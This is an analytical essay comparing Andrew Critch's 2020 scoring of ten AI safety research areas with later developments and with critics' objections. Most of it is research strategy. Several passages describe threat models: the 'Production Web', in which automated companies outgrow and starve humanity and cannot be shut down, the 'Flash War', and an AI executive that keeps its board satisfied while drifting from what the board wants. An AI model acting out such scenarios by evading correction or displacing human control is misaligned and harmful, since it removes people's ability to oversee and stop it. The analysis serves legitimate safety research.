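# The 2020 ranking of AI safety research areas, compared with what happened next

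## What was ranked in 2020 and how to check it

The 2020 ranking is a table that scores ten areas of AI research out of ten for how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. It comes from Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a long post published on 19 November on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, but wrote in a personal capacity. He wrote for students and established AI researchers who were thinking of moving into a new field to reduce the danger, so the table amounts to career advice. Research on making AI systems' reasoning understandable to people scored 8, and research on teaching AI systems what people want scored 1. Other researchers disputed the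 order in the comments.

The post grew out of about two years' work on a much longer report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020). ARCHES considers how each of twenty-nine research directions might lower the risk of extinction and how each might backfire. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people could stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. A system could be prepotent without outthinking people at everything, and the ability to copy itself fast enough might be sufficient.

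ARCHES does not rank its twenty-nine research directions. Critch and Krueger wrote in the preface that they were not arguing for any particular prioritization, and they discussed possible harmful side effects of each direction. Five months later, Critch prioritized a different list on his own. He scored only "areas", meaning topics that groups of people already work and publish on, whereas a "direction" is a way that research could go. This excluded some topics, including intent alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to *try* to do what someone wants. It has no row in the table because Critch found too little public technical writing on it to criticize.

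Critch defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction, or worse. This is slightly broader than the scope of ARCHES, which covered only extinction. Existential safety is an extreme special case of AI safety, which also includes things like the brakes on a self-driving car. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Many people on the forum used "alignment" and "existential safety" almost interchangeably, but Critch insisted on separating them because he doubted that a world full of well-aligned systems would be a safe society.

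### The scores

| Area | Humans / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero / single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero / single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero / multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single / single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
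| Side-effect minimization | Single / single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single / single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single / single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi / single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi / single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi / multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The helpfulness score depends on what services are likely to come out of contributions to an area, and on whether those services would help existential safety. Critch did not assume that only people who care about extinction would use the results, so harmful uses lower the score. This reflects a distinction Critch and Krueger had already drawn between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment. Work on how one person can direct one AI system should help later researchers who study many people and many systems, but selling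 the resulting product before anyone has done that later research can still cause harm.

Educational value estimates how much more effective a researcher who already cares about existential safety might become by studying an area or contributing to it. It does not measure the value of teaching the subject to others, and it can differ widely from the helpfulness score. Agent foundations has the highest educational value in the table, 8, but scores only 3 for helpfulness. Accountability scores 8 for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value, because so little technical work existed to learn from.

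The neglect score measures how far technical progress in an area fell short of what Critch thought the area needed, so a higher score means a larger gap. An area with a lot of "buzz" can still score high if it produces many papers but little progress on the problem. Critch acknowledged that buzz can predict progress, because it brings people into the area.

The scores are all Critch's own, and he called them "entirely subjective." He wrote the post with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgment because he thought unfiltered opinions would start a better argument than polite ones. He did not say what would earn an area a 4 rather than a 5, so I would not rely on a one-point difference, but I would take the difference between a 1 and an 8 seriously. Low helpfulness scores are also ambiguous, as the forum user Raemon pointed out in a later review of the post. An area can score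 low because it does little either way, or because it could do a great deal of both good and harm. Agent foundations got its 3 for the second reason.

### The ten areas and their order

The rows run from the least socially complex area to the most. Critch took the classification from ARCHES, which sorts situations by how many human parties delegate tasks and how many AI systems they delegate to. The humans come first in each label, so single/single means one person and one system, as when somebody asks a chatbot for help. Multi/single means several people share one system, and multi/multi means many people use many systems that also affect one another. There is also a single/multi category, but none of the ten areas falls in it. A company or a government can count as a single human if it acts with enough unity. For the ranking, Critch added "zero" for research that leaves humans out.

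Each area's label is the simplest setting it applies to. Interpretability is therefore single/single, although a regulator might well want to use it on every system in an industry. Critch thought that problems further down the table tended to be more important and more neglected. Agent foundations is the obvious exception, because it is in the second row but has the highest neglect score for all three years.

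Researchers in out-of-distribution robustness try to make AI systems behave as intended on inputs or in situations unlike those in their training. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should make decisions, drawing on decision theory and game theory. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several AI agents by trial and error in a shared environment.

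The four single/single areas are closer to everyday products. Preference learning uses people's choices or ratings to infer what they want, in a form that can train an AI system. Side-effect minimization is the search for general ways to keep a system from doing unintended damage while it carries out a task. Human-robot interaction is the design of how people and machines, usually physical robots, work together. Interpretability researchers try to make the reasoning and decisions of AI systems understandable to people.

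That last definition covers two different research programs. Critch favored the stricter sense of interpretability, which he associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In that sense, a system is interpretable only if its structure makes its reasoning legible without extra engineering. But his list of exemplary papers also includes work by Chris Olah and colleagues on visualizing what happens inside an ordinary neural network after training. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by identifying its internal features and computations, grew out of this second program. It is fair to count it toward Critch's forecast, though it is not quite what he praised most.

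Fairness researchers alter or constrain learning systems so that their decisions meet one of the many definitions of fairness. Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Critch defined it broadly to include the design of rules and incentives for groups of self-interested participants. Accountability researchers try to make it easier to hold people or institutions responsible for what machine-learning systems do.

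### When a judgment has held up

A neglect score for 2030 is a forecast that can be checked against what happens. As of December 2026, four years remain, so a reader can only judge whether an area is on course to match its score.

Critch forecast that all ten areas would be less neglected in 2030 than in 2020. Nearly any active field advances in a decade, so progress in an area is almost no evidence that his forecast was right. The size of the forecast fall in neglect is more informative. He expected the largest falls, of four points, in interpretability (from 6 to 2) and multi-agent reinforcement learning (from 4 to 0). He expected robustness and accountability to fall by two points each and the other six areas by one, which was the most preference learning could fall because it started at 1. A forecast has held up so far if the area has moved about as much, compared with the rest, as these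 differences imply.

That movement is hard to measure because neglect compares progress with need, and the need is Critch's own estimate. For example, he gave human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 for the three years because he wanted the whole of AI research to turn toward the field eventually. He wrote that he would have given it something more like 4, 3 and 2 based on its size alone. The same problem could affect any area in the table. Somebody who thinks the need for interpretability has grown with the power of AI systems could acknowledge every advance since 2020 and still call the area neglected. It seems fairest to hold the need where Critch put it in 2020, look at the progress, and treat any growth in the need as a separate finding. Paper counts help somewhat, but they track attention more closely than progress. Better evidence would be a method that engineers now rely on, or a well-known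 failure that newer systems no longer show.

Helpfulness is harder to check, because a decade without catastrophe looks the same whether a research area lowered the risk of extinction or raised it a little. But Critch's definition depends on the services that come out of the research, and we can find out who used the results and for what. For example, he expected companies to use preference learning mostly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements, and we can look at what companies did with it. The evidence for how these uses affected the risk is weaker and indirect, such as whether a method caught a dangerous fault before release, or whether lawmakers could demand something because researchers had shown that it was feasible.

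If every large company would have developed a safety technique within a year for commercial reasons, a researcher who changes careers to work on it adds very little, even if the technique makes AI systems much safer. Critch mostly dealt with commercial incentives under neglect, but readers sometimes confused the neglect and helpfulness scores. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized Critch's post for a newsletter, thought the two lowest helpfulness scores were mainly due to companies' existing incentives. But the reason Critch gave for the robustness score was that better robustness would mostly bring releases forward. Checking Shah's explanation requires evidence of whether companies did the work unprompted, while checking Critch's requires evidence of whether the progress made released systems safer or only made them arrive sooner.

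A score can also be right for the wrong reason. Critch thought the most important use of interpretability might be to let rival institutions and nations see enough of each other's AI systems to cooperate and sign treaties. If only a model's developers ever look inside it, his score of 8 might still be right even though this argument for it was wrong. He partly anticipated this, writing that he might become less excited about the area if all the work served commercial or military ends. So I would say a helpfulness judgment has held up if people used the research largely as Critch expected and, as far as anyone can tell, it affected risk in the direction he expected. It has failed if the main uses or their effects went against his expectations. The judgment stays open if it depends on what companies would have done without the research and no comparison exists to settle that.

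Judging research areas by how they are used is consistent with Critch's own view. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued that no technical field, including AI alignment and AI safety, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

Educational value is mostly hard to check this way, because a change in how a researcher thinks leaves few public traces. Five areas provide the best tests of the ranking. Preference learning and robustness have the lowest helpfulness scores, so clear evidence that either one reduced existential risk would count heavily against the ranking. Interpretability ties with accountability for the highest score. Critch's boldest neglect forecast was that neither interpretability nor multi-agent reinforcement learning would be neglected at all by 2030, and he expected the latter to be unhelpful on the whole. Computational social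 choice, which scored 7, is his most distinctive recommendation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who questioned much of the post in the comments, found the gap between its score and multi-agent learning's notable, and said he would have put such areas in a different order.

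## The case for the ranking: aligned AI systems do not make a safe society

About half of Critch's motivation for publishing the ranking was a worry that progress in alignment would not be enough to prevent extinction. Alignment research usually concerned one person and one AI system. Critch thought alignment researchers were repeating the mistake of other AI researchers before them, who had built ever more capable systems as a step toward safe and useful products without thinking far enough ahead about the effects on society.

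He argues that companies will make AI systems reliable and obedient without much outside help, because customers pay for that. But a society full of such systems could still destroy itself, so the research in short supply is whatever helps people govern them together.

### Commercial incentives and faster release

One of Critch's two reasons for giving robustness a helpfulness score of only 1 was its effect on release dates. Suppose a company will sell self-driving cars once they crash less than once in a million miles. If outside researchers help it reach that level two years early, the cars are no safer than they would have been, and lawmakers have two years less to prepare. When Christiano questioned this in the comments, Critch confirmed that he treated reliability as roughly the only factor in a company's decision to release.

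His second reason was that robustness researchers seldom think deeply about society, which leaves the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of the technology it helps build. The closest Critch could find to an exception was a 2018 paper on robust AI and robust human organizations by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, which had eight citations.

Preference learning also scored 1. The advertising industry had always needed to know what people want, so Critch expected the field to advance whether or not anyone worried about extinction. He accepted that preference learning helps with alignment, but thought alignment research was generally unhelpful to existential safety. He argued that better-aligned systems reach the market sooner, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties on how to use them.

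Critch saw two main ways that alignment research might still help. People could use it as a metaphor for making AI as a whole compatible with human survival, but the metaphor leaves out what he considered most dangerous, the interactions among many parties. Or somebody could build a powerful aligned system specifically to make the world safer. He objected that this amounts to taking over the world for its own good, and that lots of people shouldn't be encouraged to try it.

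He knew that this would be unpopular on a website named after alignment. In 2011, after thinking for some months about a presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, he had concluded that deep learning would take off and that the world would therefore need a lot of alignment work. By 2020 he similarly expected alignment to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and to create a need for what he called "AI civility", which many alignment researchers considered redundant or premature.

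### Why obedient systems could cause a disaster together

Critch described giving everyone an AI system that serves them well as "turning up the volume" on each person's agency. People with conflicting aims would pursue them more effectively, and society might become no healthier. Critch wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. For that, outsiders must be able to see what a system is doing and that it is beneficial and fair, or people will fight over it. He thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems having the wrong objectives for their users or creators.

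The law is better at punishing harm caused by one responsible party than harm that arises between two systems when neither is clearly at fault. Critch expected harm between systems to become a serious problem soon after developers had dealt with single-party harm well enough to sell their products legally. He gave side-effect minimization only a 4 because its researchers were mostly still trying to stop a system from botching its own user's task.

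Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with interaction directly, but it scored 2. Critch thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He saw the most promise in teaching separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. But machines that cooperate with one another faster and better than people do might gradually displace people.

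Critch used arithmetic to show how demanding safety becomes at the scale of a society. Suppose that AI systems carry out 1,000,000 operations, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. If each is safe with probability p, the chance that all of them are safe is p raised to the power of 1,000,000. For that chance to be 55%, p has to be about 99.99994%, which allows only about six failures in ten million operations. A failure rate of one in a million would give a 37% chance that all the operations are safe, and a rate of one in 100,000 would give a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

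He made the same point about damage that adds up, such as pollution. If society can absorb 100 units of damage, a million operations can cause at most 0.0001 units each on average. (Critch wrote 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than his own premise requires.)

The first calculation is most worrying if the operations can fail separately. If a million uses of one system would either all be safe or all fail, then 55% confidence in that system gives 55% confidence that all million uses will be safe. The arithmetic also supports work on individual systems at least as much as work on their interactions. Critch's six examples of operations include a person delegating a task, a company deploying a system in a new setting, and an AI system upgrading another. Only one of the six is specifically about interaction between two AI systems. He acknowledged that it is partly a robustness question whether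 something that was safe 1,000 times under controlled conditions will be safe 1,000,000 times in a changing world, but he counted this toward robustness's educational value and left its helpfulness score at 1.

The 2020 post contained no concrete story of how interacting systems could kill everyone, but four months later Critch supplied several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the main one, the "Production Web," companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold back lose business, so nearly all automate. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need anything from human-run businesses. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they have done harm. By the time everyone agrees the companies are dangerous, people depend on them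 too much to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varied the details. In one version engineering jobs disappear before management jobs, and in another the banks automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because companies still face competitive pressure to produce. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process," meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. When a group is walking to a restaurant, for example, the others keep going if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI system might achieve little while every other company is still under pressure.

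In a shorter story, the "Flash War," two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, with orders to retaliate massively against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone, whether the machines retaliate automatically or misinform the people in charge.

These stories support the ranking less than they may seem to. The Production Web companies run on opaque learned objectives that are misaligned with human survival, so better alignment might have saved everyone. Critch also acknowledged that more reliable detection systems would make the accidental war less likely. He called it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give AI systems the right preferences and to reduce the competitive pressure. That is a much higher opinion of alignment than a score of 1 suggests. One reader, who had assigned the post to everyone they had ever mentored on alignment,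 still thought it oversimplified the economics, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

### Research that makes regulation feasible

If competition is the problem, somebody has to change the rules for all the competitors at once. Critch thought the most important thing computer scientists could do for existential safety was to anticipate governance demands and show that companies can meet them. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. Lawmakers usually hesitate to require what looks impossible. If the necessary technique is ten years away, large companies can dismiss the demand as unreasonable, but a working method makes the demand harder to dismiss. A company that meets the demand voluntarily also makes it harder for rivals to claim that nobody can. Critch insisted that researchers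 not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because the strategy depends on people trusting claims of feasibility.

The thesis explains most of the high scores. Interpretability got an 8 partly because it should help developers avoid misjudging their own systems. It should also let outsiders hold companies to account for the principles built into a system, perhaps before those principles cause large-scale harm. Critch also hoped it would support treaties, drawing on work in game theory in which players who can partly see one another's intentions cooperate more easily.

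Critch justified accountability's score of 8 by comparing technology companies with drug companies. To work with dangerous viruses, a drug company has to show that it can handle them safely, follow standard procedures and submit to outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could try to build a misaligned superintelligence in a private laboratory under virtually no public rules. Critch hoped that researchers who were already uneasy about opaque products would become uneasy about opaque companies too. He welcomed the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because it established that governments could regulate what technology companies do with data. But rules about data alone would miss some powerful systems, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level without any human data. Critch thought that private uses of computing power would eventually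 need rules as well.

Fairness scored 6. Critch valued it because it makes researchers try to express a value that serves society as a whole, and because it is unfair to endanger all of humanity without giving everyone a say. Agent foundations could help too if people applied it to fairness or accountability, but the same insights could help advertisers control public opinion. Human-robot interaction got a 6 mainly because it forces engineers to think about real people and their vulnerabilities. Critch thought there was more than a 1% chance that 100 more researchers could turn all of AI research in that direction.

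The governance argument works only where doubts about feasibility are holding a rule back. If the obstacle is lobbying or a lack of political interest, a better algorithm will not remove it. Critch's ranking therefore depends on a political judgment as well as a technical one.

### Algorithms to govern algorithms

Critch thought fairness and interpretability met existing demands. He thought computational social choice was even more important because it would meet a future demand, and he explained why with a five-step forecast.

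Critch argued that developers of powerful AI that individual users can align with their own wishes would face strong pressure to sell it. Sales would bring in money and information, while hoarding the technology would look antisocial and annoy politicians. It would therefore spread widely, in what he called the "alignment revolution." Society would then become much harder to understand, because so many people and institutions would be acting through powerful systems. People would lose track of important developments and find it harder to make the world economy serve their interests. Events would also move too fast for humans to monitor, so an "algorithmic society" would need an "algorithmic government," and somebody would have to design its algorithms. Critch thought current legal norms were much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively propose, and that researchers in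 and around social choice were the most likely to do the job well.

The fourth step is the most debatable, because people could agree to slow down or stop using the new systems while they work out how to govern them. Critch conceded that this was possible in principle but doubted that existing legal norms were developed enough to manage such an economy. He also thought that leaving the design of the rules to future AI systems would be a terrible idea, because people who had not worked on the questions themselves could not check the answers.

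The forecast also depends on powerful AI spreading widely. Critch said he might be wrong about that and welcomed research on what to do if a few developers keep the technology to themselves. Social choice would still matter in that case, since someone would have to decide whose preferences the few systems should follow. But the argument from the speed and complexity of a society of aligned systems would be much weaker.

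### How the argument changed after 2020

Critch's June 2024 warning about technical fields covered even interpretability, one of his favorite areas. He argued that its tools help developers understand what they are building and so work faster, which could worsen a race between companies. An obedient AI system can likewise help its user write the code for an unsafe one. Critch had already predicted in 2020 that companies would use interpretability to speed up their work, but he made that point in his discussion of the area's neglect and still gave it an 8 for helpfulness. If faster development counts against preference learning, it should count against interpretability too.

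Critch also qualified the idea that faster is worse. During a long delay, computing power could accumulate, and an AI system invented late could then suddenly use all of it. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4, because it helped the public understand what AI could do. An earlier release can sometimes make people safer, so a low helpfulness score needs some evidence that releasing earlier would be harmful in that particular case.

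Four months later, Critch estimated the probability of both kinds of danger in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. He added a further 50% for a slower process he called "industrial dehumanization," in which people gradually hand the economy over to machines until it no longer supports human life. These personal forecasts, which are not based on a published model, imply an 85% chance of extinction by about 2050.

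The slow process resembles the Production Web but does not require misaligned machines. Critch expected 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy without humans, and obedient AI systems could help them build it. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. This is a better argument than the 2021 stories for the claim that obedient AI systems are not enough to make society safe.

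It also makes the lowest scores in the 2020 ranking harder to defend. Critch now wrote that he was glad people were working on obedience, because it addresses much of the 35% risk. Research that reduces so large a risk seems to deserve more than a 1, unless faster release cancels most of the benefit. He still spent one to one and a half working days a week on keeping AI under control, but he considered the slower danger more neglected. His main response to it was to start a healthcare business, which fell outside the ten research areas. He wanted industries that serve people to keep enough economic power to defend human interests.

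The fullest account of the slow danger came from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, was one of the six authors. The paper argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human workers and human thinking. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. To survive, even terrible governments have had to keep enough people alive and working.

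AI could end that dependence even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Wages have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If machines do most of the work, people lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their influence shrinks, or AI companies might outbid them for land and energy.

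Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient." This supports the main premise of Critch's ranking, but alignment could still be essential. Critch's helpfulness score of 1 also depends on his claims that companies will do the work anyway and that extra research mostly speeds up release. Kulveit and colleagues did not endorse his alternatives either. They offered some proposals for slowing the process but wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

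Their argument also depends on AI replacing most human labor. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt AI development while companies and governments still need human workers, who would then still have some bargaining power.

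## The case against it: alignment comes first

Most of Critch's critics agreed that obedient AI systems would not be enough to make a society safe, but they doubted that this made alignment research nearly worthless, or that the areas he preferred would do more good. They objected in the comments under his post, and Critch answered some of them around the end of March 2021, when he published the Production Web story. Christiano and Shah were partly defending their own field, since each had led one of the six papers Critch listed as good examples of preference learning.

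### A direct route to lower risk

Critch had named two ways that alignment could help with existential safety, but Christiano thought these left out the main one, which he called "a direct path for impact." AI systems might end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This will happen less often if developers have better control over what their systems try to do.

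Christiano couldn't tell which step Critch rejected. Critch might think that developers would gain this control anyway, that they would hold their systems back until they had it, or that other dangers were much larger. Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual opinions came from unusual estimates of the size of various risks, and said that an argument about their relative size was the main thing that could change his own mind.

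Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, argued similarly that a powerful system could go wrong because people specify its objective badly, or because training gives it a different goal from the one they specified. If either failure could be catastrophic, alignment is "necessary, but not sufficient" for existential safety. If so, Critch's low score depends on his predictions about what companies will do.

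The forum user Nisan said that accepting those predictions would require alignment to be so easy that any product good enough to pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits would also be aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan didn't think it was that easy. This seems to me the best objection to the commercial argument, because a company with a strong incentive to make its product obedient can still stop well short of what existential safety requires.

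Shah was more confident in companies' existing incentives to avoid alignment failures. He put the risk of an existentially bad failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future, and he said those incentives were the main reason the figure was so low. He and Critch might therefore have agreed about companies. But Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope with AI, so he still disagreed with Critch about which problem needed more work.

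Like Critch, Christiano opposed taking over the world to make it safer. But he pointed out that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements without anyone taking over the world.

### Meeting governance demands with the lowest-scored research

Shah liked Critch's plan to show lawmakers that their demands are feasible, but thought it was a reason to work on the two areas at the bottom of the ranking. He expected most demands to take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P," where P is a vague phrase such as "fairness". To meet such a demand, researchers would first work out which behaviors have the property. They would then find a training signal that rewards those behaviors, and use robustness research to make sure the system keeps behaving that way in new situations.

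Shah called the search for a training signal the "specification problem." He thought four of the six preference-learning papers on Critch's list were clearly about it. He was less excited about a fifth, which dealt mostly with inferring what people want, although he had led it. He predicted that within a decade this approach could ensure that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

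Christiano also applied Critch's own arithmetic to robustness research. He replied that the area's goal is basically to check that something safe in controlled tests will stay safe a million times in a changing world, and he asked why Critch gave it a 1. One possible reason is that the hard part is recognizing harm. If nobody can tell during training that a behavior will damage society, robustness only makes the damage more consistent. But Christiano thought many people had the intuition that much of the harm would come from behavior developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training.

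Other commenters argued that the higher-scoring areas depend on the lower-scoring ones. William_S guessed that people's exact preferences about fairness have no simple formula, so AI systems would have to learn them. Nisan imagined an agent that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third, and thought a sloppily aligned agent might not be good enough for that. Nisan also thought better alignment techniques could themselves support a demand that companies not release products that do things no one wants.

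These arguments show that the areas complement one another, but not that alignment should come first. Shah's procedure starts with somebody deciding which behaviors count as fair. People disagree about that, and social choice studies how to settle such disagreements. William_S also said he could accept that companies would make the necessary progress in preference learning anyway, in which case Critch's advice to new researchers would still hold.

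### Whether existing institutions could manage aligned AI

Christiano saw two obvious ways for a society to use aligned systems without inventing an algorithmic government. A company or government could direct an AI system much as one person does, using the same alignment techniques. AI systems that represent individuals could also deal with one another through markets and democracies. If society becomes too complicated for people to follow, AI could help them, but that too requires systems that represent their users well.

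He agreed that many important problems would remain. But he wanted people to improve institutions directly, which mostly isn't AI research, and to make AI better at the tasks that help guide society. He considered the second among the most important kinds of research other than alignment. Neither looked much like computational social choice to him, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for the job.

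Critch answered that the openness a system needs to fit into society depends on its structure as well as its objective. A very well-aligned system might rebuild itself to be more open because its users would want it to, but Critch preferred to design systems to be open from the start. He thought this was necessary to get existential risk below about 3% or 1%. That target explains some of the disagreement, because alignment research could remove most of the risk and still leave more than 1%.

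Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, distinguished three kinds of progress: in AI capability, in aligning one system with one user, and in aligning all AI systems together with society. In her view, if the alignment of single systems falls behind capability, the future will contain almost nothing people value. If single systems are aligned but society-wide alignment falls behind, a small minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or factions may go to war. If both kinds of alignment keep up, everyone benefits.

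Which problem deserves more work depends on how fast each would advance by default, how hard each is, and whether society-wide alignment needs progress on single systems first. It also depends on how bad rule by a minority would be for everyone else. Kosoy was not convinced that Critch had judged these factors correctly, and asked for more detailed arguments. Critch replied by pointing her to his new stories.

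Christiano asked Kosoy what kind of alignment technique could serve an individual but not a firm or a government. She replied that if there are only a few powerful systems, anyone who hijacks the interface gains enormous power. She added that somebody has to decide how to combine people's wishes before instructing the system, and a powerful optimizer could magnify any mistake in that decision. She thought the most natural solution was an AI system that collects and combines everyone's input. Christiano considered this an unlikely route to a good future, and probably an undesirable one if it meant replacing the state. Kosoy's answer gives more detailed support to Critch's view that social choice would matter even if powerful AI does not spread widely.

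Christiano questioned the Production Web story, asking why companies with aligned AI managers would stop serving their own shareholders. Critch explained that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them because the meetings slowed the company down, and that every board would wish the others weren't doing the same. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. They largely agreed about what might happen, but Christiano wanted to reduce the disadvantages of aligning AI so that boards would sacrifice less alignment, while Critch wanted to help the boards reach an agreement.

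Christiano also doubted that competition would put human values at much of a disadvantage. He estimated that if people on average reinvest 99% of their income, someone who reinvests only 95% in order to spend more on human needs would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he thought that ruthless organizations could gain a decisive lead early on.

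Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in, because honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everybody else, and a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Another commenter offered a counterexample based on the Flash War: two governments might delegate military decisions to well-meaning systems that are bad at bargaining and that sincerely recommend threats leading to a war nobody wants. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand so much power to systems that could not forecast the danger.

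The same dispute continued over gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to a slow loss of influence as it happens, with help from powerful AI, unless that AI is severely misaligned. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that giving everyone a personal aligned assistant would not be enough, because states and corporations also compete for influence in pursuit of their own goals. It accepts that the assistants would help at the margin.

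### Bad demands for accountability

Filan mainly objected that Critch wrote as though demands for accountability were good by default, when many are unjust or do little for existential safety. Large companies can capture their regulator, which then treats them leniently and shuts out new competitors. Lawmakers can also regulate an activity they don't understand and have no wish to permit. Filan gave abortion rules in conservative US states and gun rules in liberal ones as examples that most people would recognize, depending on their politics.

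Filan objected in particular to Critch's praise of the GDPR as a step toward humanity's control of technology companies. He argued that a corporate board already makes a company serve some people's interests, and that European regulation only changes whose interests and which ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the details. But he conceded that giving more people a say probably does reduce the risk of extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's dangers.

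Critch replied that the GDPR was a good first step, and that later rules should probably stop AI systems from using people's data to deceive or manipulate them. He valued fairness research, even if its existing definitions are poor, because people fight less when things are fairer. He agreed with Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. This makes his advice harder to follow, since a researcher now has to make a political judgment about a demand before working on the technique that would satisfy it.

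### A rival set of scores

In 2022 a reader of the post published alternative scores, made up on the spot from intuition. They are weak evidence about which areas help, but they show where someone with a different view of alignment would disagree with Critch.

| Area | Helpfulness, Critch | Helpfulness, 2022 reader | Neglect in 2020, Critch | Neglect in 2022, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
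| Agent foundations | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The two sets of helpfulness scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.16. The neglect scores have a correlation of about 0.7, although they describe different years. With only ten areas these figures are rough, but they suggest that the two people saw a similar pattern of progress and disagreed about what the progress was good for. The largest gap is seven points, on preference learning. The two scores were within a point on interpretability, robustness and multi-agent learning, so the reader supported alignment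 but did not share Shah's high opinion of robustness.

### What evidence could settle

Six of the disagreements concern things that people can observe, at least in part.

- Do companies supply alignment without prompting? Critch's lowest scores require them to do it for commercial reasons. It counts against him if the main methods came from people worried about catastrophe, or if companies stop at a level of alignment that sells products but leaves dangerous faults.
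- Does better alignment lower risk, or only speed up release? Critch thought companies release a system once it is reliable enough, while Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities. Christiano took up the question again in 2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- Does interpretability deliver? Critch and the 2022 reader both scored it near the top, so a failure here would embarrass both. The best evidence would be dangerous faults that developers found by looking inside a model, or outsiders using the same methods to check a company's claims.
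- Do failures between agents matter most? An accident supports Critch if each system did roughly what its user wanted and the harm came from their interaction. If one system was pursuing something its user didn't want, it supports his critics.
- Does anyone use social choice to govern AI? Critch expected a growing need for its algorithms, whereas Christiano expected existing institutions to do most of the work.
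- Does the law wait for research? Critch's case for accountability and fairness assumes that lawmakers hold back until a technique exists. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, replied that regulators could already audit AI developers without any new technology.

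## Preference learning: did companies develop it without prompting?

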